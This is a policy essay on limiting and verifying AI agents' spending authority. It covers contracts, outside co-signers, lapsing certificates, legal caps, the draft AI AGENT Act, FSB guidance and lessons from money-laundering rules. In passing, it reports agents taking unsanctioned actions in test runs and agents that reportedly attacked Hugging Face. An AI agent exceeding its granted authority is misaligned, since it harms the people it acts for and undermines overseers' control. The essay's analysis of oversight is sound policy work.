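$$P(\text{public}) = P(\text{noticed}) \times P(\text{traced} \mid \text{noticed}) \times P(\text{disclosed} \mid \text{traced}).$$

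Ten public incidents would imply about 14 in total if each of these three things happens 90% of the time, and 80 if each happens half the time. Nobody has good figures for these rates, which probably differ between AI companies and everyone else.

Changes in reporting also affect the number of known incidents. On 16 September, OpenAI said it would begin regularly publishing reports of unexpected or unauthorised AI behaviour, and it released six that day, according to Soni. A later rise in known incidents could come from more misbehaving agents or from more disclosure. A company that publishes no reports will look safer than OpenAI if incidents are simply counted.

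Controlled tests come closer to a rate because the testers know how many times they ran the agent. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%), for a total of 19 actions. These figures show how often agents misbehaved under test conditions, but not how often a bank, a website or a government portal would have noticed.

Measuring a detection rate would require a different experiment. Testers could send known agents to services that had agreed to take part, without telling their security staff when, and count how many agents the staff reported and how many they traced to the right company. The result would probably still overstate the detection rate, because organisations that volunteer are likely to have better security than those that refuse.

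## Who could impose a limit that the organisation cannot quietly raise, and at what cost?

A firm that puts a $500 daily limit on an agent's card can usually ask the issuer for a $5,000 limit the next morning. The issuer will enforce whichever limit is in place, but nothing stops the firm from raising it.

Online gambling companies in Britain must promptly apply a customer's request to lower a deposit limit, but must wait at least 24 hours before raising it. Similarly, a firm could be free to tighten an agent's limits alone at any time, for example when the agent misbehaves, but have to wait or get somebody else's agreement before loosening them.

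### Four ways to hold the firm to $500

| Remedy | Who holds the power | What they must know | What happens when the firm asks for $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The card issuer, and an outside party with rights under the contract | Every change to the limit | The outside party hears about it, and the limit stays at $500 for 30 days |
| Second signature | An outside co-signer | Why the firm wants more | The limit stays at $500 unless the co-signer agrees |
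| Certificate that lapses | The certificate's issuer, and the shops that ask for it | The current limit | The limit rises, but the certificate stops working |
| Legal maximum | A legislature or regulator | Which cards agents use | The card issuer has to refuse |

Under one possible contract, the issuer would wait 30 days before raising a limit and immediately tell an outside party about the request. If the firm asked on 1 March to raise its agents' limit from $500 to $5,000, the outside party would hear that day and the limit would stay at $500 until 31 March. A contract that required only the report would not delay the increase, but the firm could no longer make it quietly.

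The outside party needs its own rights under the contract. If only the firm and the issuer have signed, they can delete the promise by agreement, and the issuer has little reason to refuse a good customer. A lender or an insurer could insist on those rights. Erik P, in *Response to Consultation*, a submission on AI in finance, writes that insurers in fields such as aviation already make cover conditional on documented controls. An insurer that pays for agents' mistakes would want to know about a tenfold increase in what the agents can spend.

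The issuer could instead require both the firm and an outside auditor to sign any request to raise the limit. Two signatures from inside the firm wouldn't help, because management can instruct both people.

This remedy is stricter than a delay because the auditor can refuse indefinitely, but the auditor has to understand the firm's business well enough to judge whether $5,000 is reasonable. Employees can still make urgent purchases, such as a $900 part for a machine that breaks on a Saturday, because the limit applies only to agents. A bigger problem is that the firm probably pays the auditor and could switch to a more lenient one. The issuer would need to require the departing auditor, or a regulator, to approve the new one.

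The card issuer could sign a 24-hour certificate each morning stating that the agent's limit is $500. If the firm raised the limit at noon, the issuer would not sign the next certificate, and shops that required one would refuse the agent once the current one expired the following morning. Until then, the agent could spend up to the new limit.

Erik P proposes a design without that gap. A checkpoint between the agent and its tools compares a fingerprint of the agent's current setup with the one named in its permission, and any change invalidates the permission. If the setup includes the $500 limit, raising the limit would stop the agent's next payment. If the fingerprint also covers the agent's prompt, correcting a typo there would stop the payment too. The firm could reprogram a checkpoint it ran itself, so the protection depends on who runs it. Erik P has filed related patent applications,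 and the submission reports no trial of the design.

A lapsed certificate has no effect at a shop that never asks for one. Some certificates also provide little information about the firms that hold them, as the history of website seals shows.

Under a legal maximum, the issuer would have to refuse anything above $500 a day on an agent's card, whatever the firm requested. The firm could get more only if the regulator changed the rule or granted an exception.

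EU payment law comes closest to a working example. Banks must normally make customers authenticate each online payment with two kinds of proof, such as a phone and a fingerprint, and the approval counts only for that amount and payee. A bank may skip this step for payments of up to €30, but only until the skipped payments total €100 or number five, depending on which the bank tracks. Neither the customer nor the bank can raise these limits. The firm's own $100 approval rule has no such running total. Other exemptions include payments to merchants the customer has marked as trusted and larger payments that a bank with low fraud rates considers safe. The rules exist to prevent fraud, so they don't limit how much a customer may delegate.

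A single maximum would also suit few firms well. An agent that orders aircraft parts may need $50,000 a day, while $500 is a lot for one that buys printer paper. A law could instead let each firm register its own limit and bind the firm to it until a notice period had passed.

All four remedies cover only the cards somebody knows about. A firm could honour its contract with one issuer and give its agents extra cards from another. Private arrangements suit a firm that wants others to trust it, since it has a reason to declare all its accounts. But a firm that wants to hide its agents' authority won't volunteer for such an arrangement, and only a law could penalise it for leaving an account out.

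### The AI AGENT Act

The US bill that comes closest to this subject is mainly about competition. Senator Mark Warner's *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026) states the bill's aim as avoiding a market for agents "dominated by a few major players". Warner introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July 2026, and the Senate referred it to its Commerce Committee, according to the official record of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). The same day, OpenAI reported that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that Warner cited the attack in presenting the bill. The bill was still pending in committee when the firm reviewed it. If it doesn't become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and need to be reintroduced.

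Senator Mark Warner's June discussion draft, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, would give people the right to appoint an agent to shop, post or change settings for them on online platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers. These platforms would have to provide an interface for the agents, but a small shop would have no duties under the provisions. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* describes the provisions as essentially portability and interoperability requirements.

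The draft defines a "custodial user agent" as one whose user has expressly authorised it in a way that is "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable". The main rules on its authority are:

- **Revocation.** The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, would set rules giving users an easy way to withdraw an agent's authority and promptly tell the platform. NIST would identify or develop standards for doing this in real time.
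- **Records.** The agent must keep real-time records of its actions and show them to the user on request, except for records the user has told it to delete.
- **Passing authority on.** The agent may not hand its authority to another company's agent unless the user has expressly and specifically allowed it. The second agent would owe the user the same duties as the first.
- **Registration.** The agent's provider must register with the FTC before the agent uses a platform's interface, and the FTC can remove a provider that breaks the rules.

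Fast revocation would stop an agent before its access token expires, but it only helps users take authority away. The draft does not stop a user from granting more authority, and it sets no maximum on spending, running time or the number of agents.

The record-keeping rule would also do little to check the 20-agent firm. The draft treats a user who runs an agent for their own purposes as the agent's provider, so if the firm counted as a user, it would keep its own records and could order them deleted. The FTC would assess compliance regularly and could investigate, but no other outsider would have a right to see the records.

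One clause in the draft could lead to a legal maximum, because it would let the FTC set special terms for agents in particular commercial settings, including the "authorized scope of delegated access". The FTC might, for example, require fresh approval once a shopping agent has spent $500 in a day. But the draft doesn't mention spending limits, so a company could argue in court that "access" means which functions an agent may use, not how much it may spend.

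Platforms could set another kind of limit themselves. The draft lets them charge or restrict agents that make too many requests, provided the limits are public and proportionate to the cost and risk. Users could not raise these limits, which would protect the platform's servers but would not show what a user had authorised.

The bill also leaves open who pays when an agent spends more than its user intended. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive booking than they expected. Existing rules fit such cases poorly. Lawmakers wrote the US rules on debit payments, for example, with people who borrow a card in mind. Under those rules, a consumer who hands someone a card generally bears the loss if that person overspends, until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transactions.

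### Denton's five possible rules

Denton wants a two-tier financial system, in which people keep their present freedom to spend but agents face separate controls. He lists five possible regulations without drafting them in detail. Applied to the 20-agent firm, they might work as follows:

1. **Registration of agent-controlled wallets.** The firm would declare each card or wallet that an agent can use. A regulator would then see 20 of them, or 60 if the firm told the truth about a larger number.
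2. **Enhanced API management.** Payment companies would control more closely how agents connect to their software interfaces, perhaps by giving them a separate channel.
3. **Purpose restrictions and caps.** An agent's wallet might work only at office suppliers, or only up to a certain number or value of payments.
4. **Flagging and escalation.** A payment company would pass unusual activity to someone for review, such as an agent that suddenly made 200 purchases in an hour.
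5. **Denial-of-service powers prepared in advance.** An authority could cut agents off from payments in an emergency.

The third rule is the only one that would directly impose a $500 limit, and it depends on the first. An issuer can't cap agents' cards if it doesn't know which cards agents use. Registration needs a definition of "agent-controlled". A wallet that belongs to a program is an easy case, but an employee might type the company card's number into a browser and then let an agent finish the order. Counting that card as agent-controlled might mean registering millions of ordinary cards, but if it is excluded, a firm could avoid registration by having an employee start every purchase.

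Denton leaves open who should hold these powers. He suggests that a central bank could control the emergency measures where financial stability is at risk, consumer regulators could run the register, and industry standards could cover the interfaces. He also mentions a new authority for agents. Dividing the work would stop any one body from controlling agents' access to money, but an issuer that saw a firm exceed its registered limit would need to know which body to tell.

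### What regulators have said so far

The Financial Stability Board (2026), an international body of national financial authorities, consulted in June 2026 on how financial institutions should adopt AI. Its draft guidance advised firms to limit what their agents can do and to require human approval for high-risk actions, such as transactions above certain thresholds, according to Khaleej Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). The 20-agent firm's $100 rule is one such threshold.

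The FSB strengthened its advice in the final version on 15 October. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. The FSB also dropped a suggestion to treat agents as "synthetic employees", because agents don't reason like people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) reports the FSB's warning that an agent's capabilities can change when it gets new tools or prompts. A bank that checked an agent in January would have to check it again after adding a tool in June.

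This guidance isn't binding, and it covers only agents that financial institutions run for themselves. A bank could follow all of it and still let a customer's agent spend without limit. It may matter more for the banks' own agents, because supervisors can already inspect banks' systems, while most other companies that run agents have no such examiner. A supervisor who adopted the guidance could ask to see a bank's approval trigger and compare it with the actual setting.

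Erik P's submission criticises the FSB for relying on human oversight after accepting that people can't monitor agents' decisions in real time at scale. It recommends automatic checks at the moment of each action instead, like those at a cash machine, which pays another bank's customer only after several parties have confirmed that the withdrawal is valid. The criticism is fair for rules that require human approval of thousands of actions a day, but it applies less to rules that require approval only for a few large payments.

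US Senator Mark Warner (2026) announced that he had written to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to encourage the Treasury to develop rules on agents in financial services.

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems mainly by their purpose, so running without supervision does not by itself put an agent in a stricter category. For high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants or assessing people's creditworthiness, developers must design the system so people can oversee and interrupt it, and deployers must keep its logs for at least six months. These duties did not yet apply in December 2026. An agent that buys keyboards would not normally count as high-risk, and the Act doesn't cap what any agent may spend.

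### What money-laundering rules suggest

Governments already require banks to establish who their customers are, watch for suspicious transactions and report them. Denton takes these duties as evidence that the same approach could work for agents, and argues that enforcement doesn't have to be perfect as long as it makes unwanted behaviour difficult enough.

Anti-money-laundering rules have been far from perfect. In 2011 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities seized or froze less than 1% of the world's illicit money flows, and probably nearer 0.2%. The figure understates what the rules achieve, because it leaves out criminals who were deterred and investigations that used bank records without recovering money. But it shows that a determined criminal has a good chance of keeping the money.

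The rules are also expensive, especially for small banks. The US Government Accountability Office found that, among 11 banks it studied, compliance made up about 2% of operating expenses in 2018 at each of the three smallest but less than 1% at each of the three largest. Much of the work produces reports that investigators don't seem to use. In a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for US banks, the median bank said about 4% of its reports prompted a follow-up from law enforcement. However, investigators may use other reports without contacting the bank, and the institute has an interest in showing that the rules are wasteful.

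Some of the harm falls on customers who have done nothing wrong. A bank may close the accounts of a whole group it considers risky, a practice called de-risking. The European Banking Authority warned in 2022 that this was shutting out legitimate customers, including refugees and charities. Nobody has a reliable count of wrongly closed accounts, partly because banks often can't tell customers why they closed an account. The law generally forbids them to reveal that they have reported someone.

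Wrongful closures are hard to avoid when offences are rare. Suppose a payment company has a million business accounts, and 1,000 of them have agents that exceed their limits. If its software flags 90% of those accounts and 1% of the others, it will flag 900 accounts correctly and 9,990 wrongly. If the company closed every flagged account, about 11 out of 12 closures would be mistakes.

A bank told to report "excessively autonomous" customers would have even less evidence to work with than it has for money laundering. Money launderers try to hide where money came from, so banks look for signs of a crime, such as payments that make no sense for the customer's business. An agent with too much authority need not leave any sign. Its $90 purchase is legal, uses the firm's own money and looks the same as a purchase by an agent under a strict limit.

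Enforcing a known limit is much easier than detecting crime. An issuer with a $500 daily limit on record only has to add up the day's payments, and it will rarely refuse one by mistake. Experience with money laundering therefore supports Denton's caps on registered wallets more than his proposal to flag unusual activity. Flagging could still help catch stolen cards or faulty agents, but a person should review each case before anyone closes an account.

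The duty to identify customers carries over best. If three issuers have verified the same company, a regulator can add up the limits on its agents' cards even if the company uses different agent names at each issuer. Like the proposed identity checks for cloud customers, this verification would show who holds the accounts but not whether an agent is using them.

### Surveillance of people through their agents

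An agent may read its user's email, book a medical appointment and order the prescription. A record of these actions could reveal much more than a card statement, because it may include what the user asked for and why. If companies had to collect such records to enforce limits, police and advertisers would want them too, and thieves would have more data to steal. People who have never exceeded a limit would bear most of this risk, since they make up most users.

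Senator Mark Warner's draft would forbid custodial agents to use a person's data for advertising, profiling or any purpose beyond the service the person asked for. Users could not waive this protection, even by agreeing to terms of service. But the rule covers agents and not every company that handles their payments. Luitel would let only the companies taking part in a task see the task's reference number.

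For a spending limit, regulators could restrict an auditor's access to data much further. To check the $500 limit, the auditor needs the limit, the day's total and the history of changes, but not the names of the shops or the items. Limits on an agent's access to data are harder to check this way, because the auditor may have to see which files the agent opened to know whether that was allowed.

Another reply is to check only high-risk actions. Luitel suggests that a bank transfer or the release of medical records could trigger a fresh confirmation. Erik P would require outside assessment for agents in large-scale finance or critical infrastructure but only basic checks for those whose actions are limited and reversible. This would spare most people the stricter checks, but it brings back the problem of ten $90 purchases that each look low-risk. The issuer would still need a running total,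 which it can keep without recording what the agent bought.

### More power for large payment and cloud companies

If outsiders trusted only limits enforced by Visa or Amazon, firms would have to use Visa or Amazon to prove they kept their promises. Smaller competitors might not be able to afford the necessary systems. Some of the large companies also sell agents or agent services, and they could use safety as an excuse to shut out rival agents. This problem would get worse as the limits became more important.

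Warner's bill addresses this more directly than it addresses limits. Under the draft, platforms would have to admit agents on fair and non-discriminatory terms and offer rivals an interface equivalent to the one their own services use. A platform that refused an agent on security grounds would have to explain the refusal to the agent's provider and the FTC. The provider would get time to fix the problem (the draft suggests 14 days) and could appeal.

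These safeguards make strict enforcement harder. The draft lets a platform refuse an agent if its provider hasn't registered, it repeatedly helps with fraud, its user has withdrawn consent, or it fails the platform's security standards, but not if it exceeds a spending limit. An agent that ignored its user's instructions would break its duty to the user, but the remedy would come from the FTC, possibly months later. To support autonomy caps, a law would have to make exceeding a registered limit a reason to refuse a payment, and require large companies to apply that rule to their own agents too.

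Open standards would also help, because a firm could then get equally good evidence from a small bank. Erik P warns that if a few companies controlled the systems for checking consent and liability, finance would come to depend on them as it already depends on a few technology suppliers.

### People who build their own agents

A rule that shops admit only registered agents might mostly keep out individuals, even though it is intended to control powerful organisations. Large AI companies could register easily, but a student running a downloaded model on a laptop has no compliance department to handle registration. An unregistered agent couldn't buy a book, however carefully the student had limited it.

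The draft would require the student to register with the FTC before using a large platform's agent interface. The student could register with just a self-attestation, but the FTC or a certification body would then have up to 180 days to evaluate it. The draft doesn't specify whether the agent could use the interface in the meantime. The student would also have to meet duties, such as loyalty to the user, that Warner designed for companies serving other people.

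Free certification would lower this barrier. An automated service already issues free security certificates to websites, which shows that free certification can work on a large scale. A similar service could confirm that the student controls the agent, but it couldn't check a limit set on the student's own laptop. The student's bank could sign a statement of a spending limit at little cost because it already has the figure.

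Shops could also admit uncertified agents but have better protection against losses when an agent is certified. Online card payments already work like this. When a shop uses an extra identity check called 3-D Secure, the card issuer, rather than the shop, usually bears the loss from a fraudulent payment. A shop that skips the check can still take the payment, but at its own risk. Under a similar rule for agents, the shop could sell the student a $20 book without a certificate and ask for one before selling a $2,000 laptop. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that Warner's bill has a related incentive, since the law would presume that a certified agent's provider had met its duties unless someone proved otherwise.

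Making liability protection conditional on a cap would exclude fewer people than refusing service, but it is a weaker way to enforce the cap, because a firm willing to bear the losses could run agents without any limit.

### Providers that earn more when agents do more

Payment companies often take a percentage of each purchase, cloud companies charge by the hour, and model providers charge by the amount of text, so each earns less when it enforces a strict limit. A provider might interpret the rules generously for a large customer, advise that customer on how to qualify for a higher limit, or make little effort to find unregistered agents.

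Suppose the issuer earns 1% of what the 20 agents spend. If it let each agent spend $5,000 a day instead of $500, and they all did, total spending would rise by $90,000 a day and the issuer would earn an extra $900 a day, or about $330,000 a year. A fine deters an issuer that cares only about money if

$$p \times F > G,$$

where $p$ is the chance of getting caught, $F$ is the fine and $G$ is the extra income. If a regulator catches one in ten such issuers, the fine for a year of this would have to be more than $3.3 million. Regular audits would raise $p$ and allow a smaller fine.

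A provider that faces a large fine for missing one breach but no penalty for turning away honest customers will turn away too many of them, as banks' treatment of risky customers shows. Liability protection could correct this if it covered providers that enforced the recorded limit correctly and reported changes on time, even if the firm had secretly given its agents another card. Regulators could also penalise providers for refusing customers without good reason.

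### Moving to another country

A firm that dislikes one country's maximum could get its agents' cards from a foreign issuer and rent computers abroad. If enough firms did this, the country would lose business without reducing agents' authority. Governments that expect this may decide not to set a maximum.

One response is to apply the rule to the firm and its sales as well as to its payment company. A country could require every company that does business there, including foreign ones, to register its agents' cards, and could make local merchants' banks refuse payments from agents without a registered limit. Card networks already pass information between issuers and merchants' banks in different countries. The rule would work best against firms that need customers or suppliers in that country. It would also block some foreign agents whose owners had done nothing wrong except fail to register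 in yet another country.

The FSB could help national authorities agree on common thresholds, but each country would still have to write them into its own law. One powerful government can sometimes impose a financial rule on much of the world, as the United States did with sanctions when it pressed the EU to have Iranian banks cut off from SWIFT. A limit on ordinary companies' agents would have less political support than sanctions, and it would not affect an organisation that runs its own model on its own computers abroad and has people make all its payments.
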